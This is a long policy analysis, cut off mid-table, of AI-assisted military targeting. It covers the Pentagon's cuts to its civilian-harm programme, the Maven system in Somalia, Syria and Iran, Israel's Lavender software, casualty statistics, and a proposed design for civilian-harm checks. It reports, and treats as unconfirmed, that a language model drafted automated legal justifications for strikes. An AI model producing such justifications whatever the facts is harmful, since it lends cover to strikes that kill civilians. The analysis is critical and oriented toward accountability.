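Before the war with Iran, the programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Other counts start from 150 to 170 people, but the cut is more than four-fifths in all of them. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that nine of his ten civilian harm staff had moved to other jobs, Stars and Stripes reports. ProPublica puts the original team at 16 and says CENTCOM considered nine the minimum. By both accounts, one person remained at CENTCOM, which later carried out more than 13,600 strikes in Iran.

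CENTCOM's handling of reports of civilian deaths shows the effect most clearly. In May 2026 a senator asked Cooper about reports that strikes had hit 22 schools and several hospitals in Iran, and he said there was no way to corroborate them. Five days later he told the House that he had spent the weekend reviewing allegations with his team and that only one, the school in Minab, matched a US strike. Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents by then. Some of the gap is legitimate, because Israel was bombing Iran too. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that many of the incidents that deserve a first review were Israeli strikes, but a weekend is very little time to rule out the rest.

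CENTCOM had more help during the spring 2025 campaign in Yemen, when the center advised its assessment cell on which local groups' reports to trust. The Pentagon later acknowledged 153 civilian deaths for that year, excluding those from its strikes on boats (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Airwars counted at least 224 in Yemen. The military could therefore confirm a substantial share of what outsiders reported.

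A draft army memo justified the cuts by arguing that the center duplicated work done elsewhere and that the savings could go to "lethality and combat readiness". Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats constrain soldiers. At a hearing in May, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to restructuring, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). A Pentagon spokesman said that the department remained committed to minimizing civilian harm and that final decisions were pending.

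The center cost $7 million a year and the whole programme about $80 million, so the savings were small for a department of this size. The claim of duplication is also weak, because the Joint Staff disagreed with it and most of the programme's users wanted to keep it. In early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between a 65 percent staff cut, a single small office near Washington, and abolition. ProPublica reports that nine chose the staff cut, while the commands responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options. The nine accepted a deep cut when they were offered nothing milder, so ProPublica overstates the response by calling it unanimous opposition. CENTCOM gave the most specific warning, that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

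In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the programme to 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, and moving the center from the army to the Joint Staff. Hegseth had not signed the proposal by the end of August, according to Fadel and Bowman. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the group that met. No decision on the proposal appears to have become public since.

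Congress has tried to keep the work going by funding it. Just Security reports that Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal 2026, far below the $72.8 million the department once estimated it needed, and that it is unclear whether the department has spent the money on civilian harm work.

### Afghanistan and Hawija

The best evidence that civilian harm programmes can reduce harm comes from Afghanistan. In 2008 the NATO-led force set up a cell to track civilian casualties, and in 2009 the force's commander, General Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on homes. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths from air strikes fell even faster, from 552 in 2008 to 171 in 2010. The international force grew considerably over those years, so a smaller war can't explain the fall.

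Tracking alone doesn't explain it either, because commanders also changed their orders in response to the records and CNA's analysis. Deaths from air strikes rose again after the United States relaxed its rules for such strikes in 2017.

In the Dutch case, the problem was a lack of independent information. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside wrecked the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians, though planners had expected no civilian deaths. The Dutch public learned about the deaths from journalists more than four years later. In January 2025 a commission led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager found that the Dutch military had relied too heavily on American intelligence and knew too little about the people living around the factory. A Dutch officer could refuse the mission, but had too little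 information to use that power well.

The Hawija inquiry can't show whether reforms reduce harm, because Dutch aircraft stopped bombing in Iraq and Syria at the end of 2018 and there has been no comparable Dutch campaign since.

### What an AI check would need from such a programme

An AI check would depend heavily on the data that civilian environment teams collect. The center had begun to put such data into targeting software. It developed a civilian data layer for targeting and planning in the Maven Smart System, and adapted the layer for civilian harm staff at the combatant commands. Someone would have to keep it up to date.

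The check would also need people to investigate its alerts. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, the alerts took 29 hours to review. CENTCOM's one remaining specialist would need more than three and a half working days to review them, while a team of 16 could finish in under two hours. Ordinary targeting analysts could help, but they were already short of time before the war with Iran.

The software can issue alerts on the day of a strike without the assessment cells or the database, but the military would need their records to test the check.

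The military would also have to agree on how certain a positive identification must be. The DoD Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had not set common levels of certainty for the people who approve strikes. If software estimated a 20 percent chance that a barracks was really a school, one commander might call off the strike and another might proceed, and both could say they had reasonable certainty. The inspector general's *Management Advisory* (2026) recommends standard terminology for targeting, but the final version is classified.

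Colby's proposal would restore only some of this. According to ProPublica, his memo said 70 people could handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which come after a strike. To support an AI check, the regional commands would also have to assign some of the restored staff to map where civilians are and question proposed targets before a strike. ProPublica's summary of the memo mentions neither task.

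## Has AI in targeting reduced civilian harm so far?

The US military has used AI in targeting since December 2017, so its record might show whether strikes have become safer for civilians. Airwars appears to have published the only study that tests this with casualty data, in which Shabibi found that civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived. Other changes in the war could explain the increase, but the figures show no reduction.

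### Early use in Somalia

Maven's first algorithms in Somalia went to Baledogle, an airbase that housed US special forces. Shabibi compared the alleged US strikes that Airwars recorded in the two years before the algorithms arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the main figures, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

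| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

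The rise in the rate, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, is the less certain finding. Only about 9 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

How monitors collected the data may also have affected the result. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, much of the information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. If monitoring became more thorough in 2019, some of the increase would reflect better records. The same page lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that Airwars rates "confirmed" or "fair", the two strongest categories on that page. The study's minimum for four of those years is 104, so that count must include some weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its ratings.

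Official figures can't replace this data. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command still maintained in early 2020 that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had killed only two civilians, a woman and a child.

### What else changed

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. General Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations forces in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that the burden of proof had changed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

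Strikes and raids also began to increase before Maven could have had any effect. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) cites the think tank New America, which counted 13 in 2016, 38 in 2017 and 47 in 2018. The steepest increase came in 2017, when the software was present for at most a few weeks.

Vetting may have been poor for reasons unrelated to AI. A drone pilot who also worked as a strike-cell analyst in Somalia in 2018 said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*.

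It is also doubtful how much the software contributed to these strikes. Kraus reports that the special operators at Baledogle found it useless and disconnected it. They started using it again after a Maven contractor began working alongside them, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Manson told Hendrix that it remained "extremely shonky" for years. So the study's "after" period includes time when nobody was using Maven, and the Pentagon doesn't disclose which later strikes it supported.

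A before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, because both came at nearly the same time. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon withholds this information. The study found that deaths per strike did not fall, which counts against the claim that AI made the campaign safer, but they might have risen further without Maven. The current platform is also very different from the 2017 software.

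One case from Syria shows more directly how AI can contribute to harm. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the military's observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) identifies the people inside as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

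If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a better detector would have found it too. The commander needed to know who was in it, and a civilian-harm check would have had to supply that information.

### What militaries and vendors claim

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Israeli army also says its AI systems improve precision, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*. A Maven team member who witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot, because it could have recognised patterns that people missed.

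Such a benefit is possible, but none of these statements includes a casualty count. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus answers that AI can spot civilians and warning signs that people miss, but considers its overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because faster targeting may lead to more strikes.

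"Precision" can also mean either that a weapon lands where the crew aimed it or that the crew aimed at the right place. Civilians' safety depends on both. The missiles in Minab were precise in the first sense, since they hit the building that planners had chosen.

Officials' evidence is mostly about speed. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of targets dismissed because of danger to civilians. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said, "The benefit that you get from algorithms is speed".

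The military may not be able to tell which strikes used AI, and so which to study. In February 2024 the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Moore said afterwards that computer vision had helped to find them. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When asked whether AI was to blame, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

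That answer is hard to reconcile with an argument Manson heard in favour of Maven, that it tags every piece of data and so makes decisions easier to trace. The tags may exist but not reach the people who investigate civilian deaths. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US casualty assessments and found that none examined the technology used in choosing the target.

### How uncertain are the death counts?

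Researchers would need reliable casualty figures as well as a record of which strikes used AI, and the available figures can differ widely. For 2025, the Pentagon counted 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries, all from three strikes in Yemen in April, according to *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (Finley, 2026). CENTCOM had judged it "more likely than not" that these three strikes harmed civilians.

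The count leaves out several groups of possible victims:

- **Unfinished cases.** In February 2026 CENTCOM was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, Dunya News' *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians, wounded 243 in 2025* (2026) reports.
- **People on boats.** US strikes on alleged drug boats killed more than 120 people in 2025, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists" and counts none of them as civilians.
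- **Somalia.** The United States carried out a record 124 air strikes there in 2025, DeCamp (2026), in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, reports. The Guardian (2026) found that one attack, on the town of Jamaame that November, killed at least 12 civilians. Eight were children, DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia*, adds. The US military acknowledged no civilian deaths in the town, and Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates that year.

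Estimates also differ for the Yemen campaign alone (15 March to 6 May 2025). Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organisation, visited several of the strike sites, and Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, published its figures. Middle East Eye (2025) reports Airwars' estimate, and the Yemen Data Project, which tracks air strikes in the country, made its own.

| Source | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
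|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 | 243 |
| Mwatana | 208 | 341 |
| Airwars | At least 224 | – |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 |

The Yemen Data Project's estimate of deaths is the highest, at 56 percent above the Pentagon's. If researchers used the Project's count before a check was introduced and the Pentagon's count afterwards, deaths would seem to fall by 36 percent even if the actual number had stayed the same. They would need to use the same source and standard of proof throughout.

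A few strikes can also dominate a year's total. The attack on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 people by the Pentagon's count, and an official told The Intercept that a strike on a migrant detention centre killed 68. If the second was also one of the Pentagon's three strikes, the two account for 148 of the 153 deaths, and the effect of a check on the annual figure would depend far more on whether it stopped those two than on how many smaller attacks it stopped.

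The presence of AI also doesn't explain the large changes in civilian deaths from one campaign to the next. The Yemen Data Project counted 21 civilian deaths in a 12-month US-led campaign and at least 238 in the 53-day campaign that followed in 2025, which also involved more strikes. CENTCOM was already using Maven in early 2024. How much either campaign relied on the platform isn't public, but the choice of targets and the rules for striking them probably mattered more.

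### Harm per strike and total harm

AI can make each strike safer while more civilians die, because total deaths also depend on the number of strikes:

total deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

Suppose a military carries out 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.20 civilians each, or 200 in total. It then introduces a check that cuts the rate by 30 percent, to 0.14, while faster targeting doubles the number of strikes. The 2,000 strikes kill 280 civilians, 80 more than before.

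Strikes can rise by about 43 percent before total deaths exceed the original 200, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.30) is about 1.43. A check that prevents 16 percent of deaths, as in the earlier example about how often planners heed alerts, would lose its benefit if strikes rose by 19 percent. In Somalia strikes rose by 139 percent, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep total deaths from rising.

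The check in this example still prevents 120 deaths, because 2,000 strikes without it would have killed 400 people. The increase in deaths comes from the faster targeting, and a military could use the check without carrying out the additional strikes. But citing the 30 percent improvement as proof that AI as a whole had reduced harm would be misleading.

Supporters of faster targeting could reply that more strikes may shorten a war. If 2,000 quick strikes ended a war that would otherwise have taken 3,000 slower ones at the old rate, 280 people would die instead of 600. This is possible, but a large number of strikes doesn't guarantee a shorter war. Manson pointed out in April 2026 that the United States had hit more than 12,000 targets in Iran without achieving its stated aims.

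Civilian deaths per strike can also fall without any strike becoming safer. Suppose a military carries out 1,000 strikes in cities, with an average of 0.20 civilian deaths each, then adds 1,000 strikes on remote desert sites, with an average of 0.02. The overall average falls to 0.11, but total deaths rise from 200 to 220, and people in the cities are in as much danger as before. A fair comparison therefore has to separate strikes by type of target and location, and report total deaths as well as deaths per strike.

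### The missing comparison

The Somalia study compares a war with AI targeting to the same war without it. To find out whether a civilian-harm check works, researchers would have to compare targeting with and without the check, while keeping the rules and the platform used to find targets the same. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of faster targeting, or of a new commander's orders, for the effect of the check.

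Random assignment would be the most reliable way to do this. Withholding alerts during a war raises the same ethical problem as a silent trial, but a military that can't install the check everywhere at once could choose at random which headquarters get it first. The headquarters still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Investigators would look into civilian harm in both groups, ideally without knowing which strikes had gone through the check.

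Researchers should start counting when someone proposes a target, because a successful check may cancel the strike. A study of only completed strikes would miss any schools that the check saved.

Such a study would need about 900 strikes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, assuming that 1 in 7 strikes harms civilians and the check reduces that share by 30 percent. Assigning whole headquarters to each group instead of single strikes would raise the number further. At the 2025 pace of strikes in Somalia, reaching 1,800 would take more than 14 years. The campaign in Iran hit more than 900 targets in its first 24 hours, but CENTCOM had one civilian harm specialist left to investigate the results.

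No such comparison appears to have been published for Maven or any other military system. CENTCOM added checking functions to Maven after the Minab strike but has released no figures on their effect. If the Pentagon extends those functions to other commands, it could measure their effect by randomizing the order in which the commands receive them. It would first need to start recording which strikes went through the check.

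## Could a check lend cover to the strikes it is meant to restrain?

Nobody has shown that a civilian-harm check saves lives, but a military can still point to one when it defends a strike. A check gives cover when it makes strikes easier to approve or defend without making civilians safer. Officers could cite a cleared check as proof of care, or rely on the software and stop looking for civilians themselves. A military could use the tool in place of staff who might object. A lower casualty estimate could also bring more targets within the permitted limit.

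No military appears to have published records of how its officers use such a check, so most of the evidence comes from related tools, especially the software Israel used to find targets in Gaza.

### A cleared check as proof of care

Militaries defended mistakes by citing their procedures long before they used AI. The Press Democrat's *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes*, a reprint of a 2021 New York Times investigation, says the Pentagon published bare-bones summaries of civilian casualties and tended to call the few failings it admitted unavoidable and uncommon. A CENTCOM spokesman replied that "even with the best technology in the world, mistakes do happen" and that the command worked diligently to avoid harm. Yet people who worked with Talon Anvil, a secret strike cell that carried out much of the air war in Syria, said it often sidestepped the procedures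 meant to protect civilians.

Israel also cites procedure in response to criticism of its AI tools. Its military says that human analysts make the final decision on targets and that their decisions comply with the law of armed conflict, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. That response doesn't establish how much an analyst knows about each target or how long the decision takes.

A cleared check would add a time-stamped record to this kind of defence. The record would be evidence that someone ran a search, but not that the data were complete or current.

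Even an accurate clearance can pressure an officer who would rather hold back. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about a night in 2010 when he was flying one of two F-16s escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan. Attackers fired on the convoy from buildings in a town. Bombing the buildings would have complied with the law and his rules of engagement, but he and his wingman feared for the people nearby and held back. A gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. If a cockpit screen had correctly shown that the strike was within limits, he might have found his decision harder to justify to a superior.

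No official appears to have publicly defended a particular strike by saying that it passed an AI check. The danger that officials will do so is so far an extrapolation from how militaries have used other procedures.

### Automated legal justifications

A written legal opinion could provide stronger cover than a cleared search, because it addresses the lawfulness of the whole strike. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that the language model Claude, then part of Maven, was "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike along the way". The article gives no source for this and quotes no such document. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, makes the weaker claim that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

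A program told to write a justification for a strike will probably produce one for almost any target, whereas an evaluation can conclude that the strike would be unlawful. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that developers optimise language models for fluency and pattern completion, not for legal reasoning or checking facts. Even sound legal reasoning wouldn't help if the facts were wrong. A draft justification for the Minab strike based on the target database would have described a naval facility, and a lawyer could have agreed with every step of the argument even though the target was a school.

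Drafting software could still help lawyers if it listed the facts behind each conclusion and the date of the evidence for each fact. At Minab, such a list might have drawn attention to how old the identification was. But lawyers would need time to read it. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten lawyers sharing the work around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target, although they could have reviewed many of the fixed targets before the war.

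The stronger claim remains unconfirmed without an example of the drafts or a named source. The Pentagon could clarify this by disclosing how often the software advised against a strike and how often lawyers rejected its drafts.

### Do people stop looking?

In Gaza, software greatly increased the number of targets that people had to review. Tech Brew reports that, according to a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year. A Washington Post investigation cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine found that the military used AI tools to keep up the pace of strikes after it had used up a list of targets compiled over years before the war.

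In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with anonymous intelligence officers about Lavender, software that marked individuals as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

The officers said the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. After that, they said, nobody required them to examine the evidence behind each name. At that accuracy, reviewers would need to find about 100 people who were not militants in every 1,000 listed, but the army treated the test result as a reason for them to check less.

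The Israeli military says that analysts make the final call, which is compatible with this account, since an analyst can make a decision in 20 seconds. Its claim that it complies with the law is harder to reconcile with the account, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. But a few anonymous interviews can't establish how long a typical review took.

Lavender also proposed targets, so it is only a partial guide to how people would treat a check. A clearance from software built to find civilians might make a reviewer even less inclined to look for them. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first leader, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review" in an interview with Albergotti. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly expect officers to spend more time ratifying the software's output and less time questioning the intelligence behind it. They defend the delays that AI removes,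 because people use that time to doubt and verify.

The background to the Minab strike complicates this argument. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Sky documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst says that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that staff fell far behind and leaders accepted this. He also alleges that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If he is right, many entries were receiving little human scrutiny that a check could have displaced. Complacency is a greater danger in a headquarters where analysts still examine each target carefully.

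### Can software replace the people who object?

Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported for The Intercept in July that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had developed an AI assistant while its staff fell from 40 to nine. The story is based on the Department of War's annual report on the center, which describes the assistant as a prototype to help military staff analyse data about the civilian environment during operations. The headline could suggest that software now investigates civilian deaths, but that is not the purpose described in the report.

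The center built the assistant by adding its own reference material on civilian harm to AskSage, the army's AI platform. It also worked with a company on a trial version connected to Maven. During Scarlet Dragon, an exercise run by the army's XVIII Airborne Corps, civil affairs staff used the trial version to check information about the civilian environment, which cut the time needed by 97 percent. Representatives of three other corps asked for access to improved versions.

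The department gives no accuracy figure and doesn't say who reviews the assistant's output. The civil affairs staff presumably do, but validation is itself a review, so the process may be faster because the software did the tedious searching or because people checked less. An exercise with planted errors could show which happened.

The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* goes further than Turse and claims that Hegseth fired most of the civilian harm staff and replaced them with AI. The department's report doesn't support this. The center developed the assistant itself, and the army gave duplication and cost as its reasons for closing the center. ProPublica reports that CENTCOM refilled "a handful" of its civilian harm posts for the Iran campaign, which suggests that the software had not made the staff unnecessary.

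A tool can still help officials defend cuts that it didn't cause. The New Republic quotes a defense official who called Maven a "better layer of protection" for people in places the United States is attacking, but the article gives no evidence for the claim. The official's remark seems to be the closest the Pentagon has come to answering the criticism.

Wes Bryant, who lost his job in the cuts, told Turse that the Pentagon kept a small part of the programme mostly "to be able to say they are following the law". Current officials added that the center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. If so, the center can offer training and software, but it can't find out whether either would have prevented that mistake.

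An assistant of this kind mainly processes the information that staff give it, whereas a human colleague can raise a problem that nobody asked about. CENTCOM placed such colleagues, including red-team members and civilian environment analysts, in the targeting process during Operation Poseidon Archer, its 2024 campaign in Yemen. Planners can still overrule an objection, as they did in Mosul in 2016, but the commander is less likely to hear one without these colleagues.

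### Lower estimates and higher limits

Under a casualty limit, a small change in an estimate can permit a strike. Suppose officers may approve strikes expected to kill up to 15 civilians, and planners have 100 targets with an estimate of 20 deaths each. New software lowers every estimate to 12, which puts all 100 within the limit. Striking them all would then comply on paper, but it would kill about 1,200 civilians if the new estimate is right and about 2,000 if the old one was.

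A check that leads to more approved strikes doesn't necessarily lend them cover. If better data show that a building is empty, the military can strike a lawful target there without killing anyone. David Deptula, a retired general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria, because some targets required certainty that there would be no collateral damage. The magazine suggests that faster and more accurate vetting could overcome such delays. Faster approval would be a benefit if the assurances of no collateral damage were correct, but a military eager to shorten the wait has a reason to prefer software that produces low estimates of civilian harm.

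Air & Space Forces Magazine says the Israeli military reportedly raised its limit on civilian casualties in Gaza from one to 15 per high-level Hamas operative. Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine instead gave a limit of 15 or 20 for junior militants, and said commanders had several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior one. The accounts agree that the limits were high but differ on which targets they covered.

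The military's phone-based casualty estimates could also be far too low. But raising the casualty limit from one to 15 allows the same strikes as dividing every estimate by 15. Unless the software's errors were extremely large, raising the limit probably brought many more strikes within the rules than the low estimates did. People decided to raise it, and more accurate estimates would not have reversed that decision.

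### Does the promise of precision legitimise force?

In an analysis quoted by The Debrief (2026), Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett write that advocates often present AI as bringing unprecedented precision to war. They say that figures of as many as 1,700 civilian deaths in the Iran war by May 2026 call that claim into question. They also argue that AI puts "new layers of abstraction" between decision-makers and the consequences of their actions.

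The argument depends on how the law treats mistakes. If people believe that a military's methods are precise, they are more likely to see a civilian's death as an accident, and a genuine accident usually doesn't violate the law of war. Lawyers judge a commander by what was reasonable in the circumstances. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that once fast, AI-assisted targeting becomes normal, it will change what counts as reasonable, and lawyers will excuse more deaths as accidents and expect fewer precautions. Human Rights Watch also warns that the standard of civilian protection could gradually fall. All of them maintain that the legal duties still apply in full.

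The Nation (2026) compares AI with earlier military technologies, from the "electronic battlefield" of the Vietnam War to precision strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan. It argues that these technologies failed to achieve American aims and caused immense harm to civilians. This history is a reason to doubt promises about such technologies, but it doesn't show that the promises caused commanders to approve more strikes. To test that, researchers would have to find strikes that commanders would have refused if they had thought the technology less precise.

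A reputation for precision can also increase scrutiny, because people ask more questions when a precise weapon hits a school. Within two weeks of the Minab strike, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats had written to the Pentagon asking for an explanation, according to Air Force Times. The House members asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.

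### The cost of refusing useful tools

A military that rejects a check because officers might misuse it also loses the chance to save lives with it. The CNA studies that Larry Lewis co-wrote point to this loss, as does the attack on the Kunduz hospital, which an automatic search might have stopped.

Lauren Spink, a senior research adviser at CIVIC, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries "improve their track record on civilian casualties", provided that humans remain accountable. She suggests modelling how a weapon would damage civilian infrastructure, given the terrain and local building materials. But she sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time needed to assess where civilians are. She also thinks Israel's higher casualty limit further increased civilian deaths. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly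 but lacks the commitment.

Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It is unclear whether the moratorium would cover a check, since a planner who cancels a strike because of an alert has arguably based a targeting decision on it. Suspending the software that proposes targets would slow a campaign and give people more time to find mistakes. If a military suspended only its checks, planners would still work from the same outdated databases and have one fewer way to catch the errors.

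### Can logged alerts expose a bad decision?

The records a military keeps can be used against it. The New York Times used the Pentagon's own casualty assessments to find patterns of failure in the air war against the Islamic State. A log of alerts could reveal more, because it would show what officers knew before a strike. Woodcock and Dorsey explain that the legality of an attack can depend on whether the commander knew, or should have known, that the target might be a school. A log entry showing that an officer read and dismissed a warning about a school would be strong evidence that the officer knew the target might be one.

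Woodcock and Dorsey instead expect AI to make it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it. Tracing this depends largely on whether the software saves the alert, the data behind it and the officer's response. A military worried about these records could also switch off the check or raise its threshold until it produces few alerts. Talon Anvil's record suggests that units under pressure may work around a safeguard.

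People can't find problems in a log they never see. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, warns that the military often hides from Congress and the public whether its use of AI follows the laws of war. The institute also questions whether the Pentagon itself has the data to monitor the performance of its AI systems, since companies own many of them. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, when a strike causes grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

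### Signs of a working check

With access to the logs and staffing records, an auditor could look for the following signs.

| What to measure | If the check works | If it mainly provides cover |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that change a decision | Close to the share of alerts that are right | Almost none |
| Objections that people raise without an alert | Steady or rising | Falling after the software arrives |
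| Time spent reviewing targets with no alert | Roughly unchanged | Much shorter |
| Revised casualty estimates | Closer to the deaths investigators find | Lower, with no match to actual deaths |
| Staff who can investigate an alert | Enough for the number of alerts | Too few, or cut when the software arrives |
| Use of the log after a strike | Investigators see cleared and dismissed alerts | Officials cite only cleared checks |

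The share of alerts that change a decision is the easiest measure to misread. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, the software raised about 59 alerts, of which 9 were correct. If planners heeded every correct alert and dismissed every false one, only 15 percent of alerts would change a decision. A much higher share would mean planners were also altering lawful strikes because of false alerts. This may be acceptable if they only switch to a smaller weapon, but not if they let a launcher escape. If the share were 2 percent, alerts would have changed about one decision, so planners would have ignored at least 8 of the 9 correct alerts.

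A headquarters could also improve this figure by making the check worse. With the stricter threshold in the same example, the software raises about 16 alerts and 6 are correct, so planners who handled every alert correctly would change their decision after 38 percent of them. The percentage more than doubles, but the software misses three more schools or clinics. Auditors would therefore also need to look for missed sites.

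The number of objections analysts raise on their own may be the best sign of whether they are still checking targets themselves. If they questioned 20 targets a month before the software was introduced and 5 afterwards, they may have started relying on it to do the checking. The number could also fall because the software raises the same concerns first. An auditor could tell the difference by planting errors the software is known to miss and seeing whether anyone finds them.

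Congress could demand these figures for the checking functions that CENTCOM added to Maven after Minab. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defense officials about AI in targeting and protections for civilians.

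## What design, staffing and law would let a check stop a strike?

A check can stop a strike only if someone has the authority, time and information to act on an alert. Before the Minab strike, databases displayed warnings that the intelligence was old, but commanders reportedly went ahead. No military appears to have published rules for a check that would have prevented the strike, so the design here is a proposal, and each part addresses a failure in a real case.

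A hypothetical target shows how the parts would work together. In 2014 analysts recorded an army repair workshop on the edge of a port city. In 2021 the army moved out of the main hall and a technical college moved in, but nobody updated the record. In 2026 planners want to strike the workshop on the second night of a war.

### A date and a source for every fact

The workshop's entry would list each fact separately. The workshop's function comes from a 2014 report, and an image from 2017 shows military trucks in the yard. A reviewer approved the entry in 2023 without looking at anything new, so the software would treat the identification as nine years old. If the entry had only one "last updated" date, a correction to the coordinates last month would make all of it look current.

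Recording the source matters too, because a planner could mistake one piece of evidence for three if three databases copied the same 2014 report. Evidence of civilian use can also be duplicated, for example when a business directory copies its entry from the college's website.

The target database would need links to the no-strike list, recent imagery, public records and analysts' notes, so that a correction in one place reaches the others. At Minab, the analyst's correction stayed in a tool with no link to the target database. Analysts should also keep old entries when a site changes use, because the history may explain a later mistake.

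Data links can fail, as they did on the night of the Kunduz strike. If the software can't reach a database, the screen should show that nobody has checked the target, and planners should treat it as unresolved.

### When to warn and when to block

Whether a check triggers a hard stop or a soft alert should depend on the strength of the evidence and the time available. A hard stop on every doubtful target would delay many lawful strikes, but a soft alert on a known hospital would be too easy to dismiss.

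| Evidence | Response | Who can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| The aim point is on a no-strike site | Hard stop | The regional commander or a designated representative |
| Two independent sources indicate civilian use | Hard stop | A reviewer, or a senior officer if the reviewer objects |
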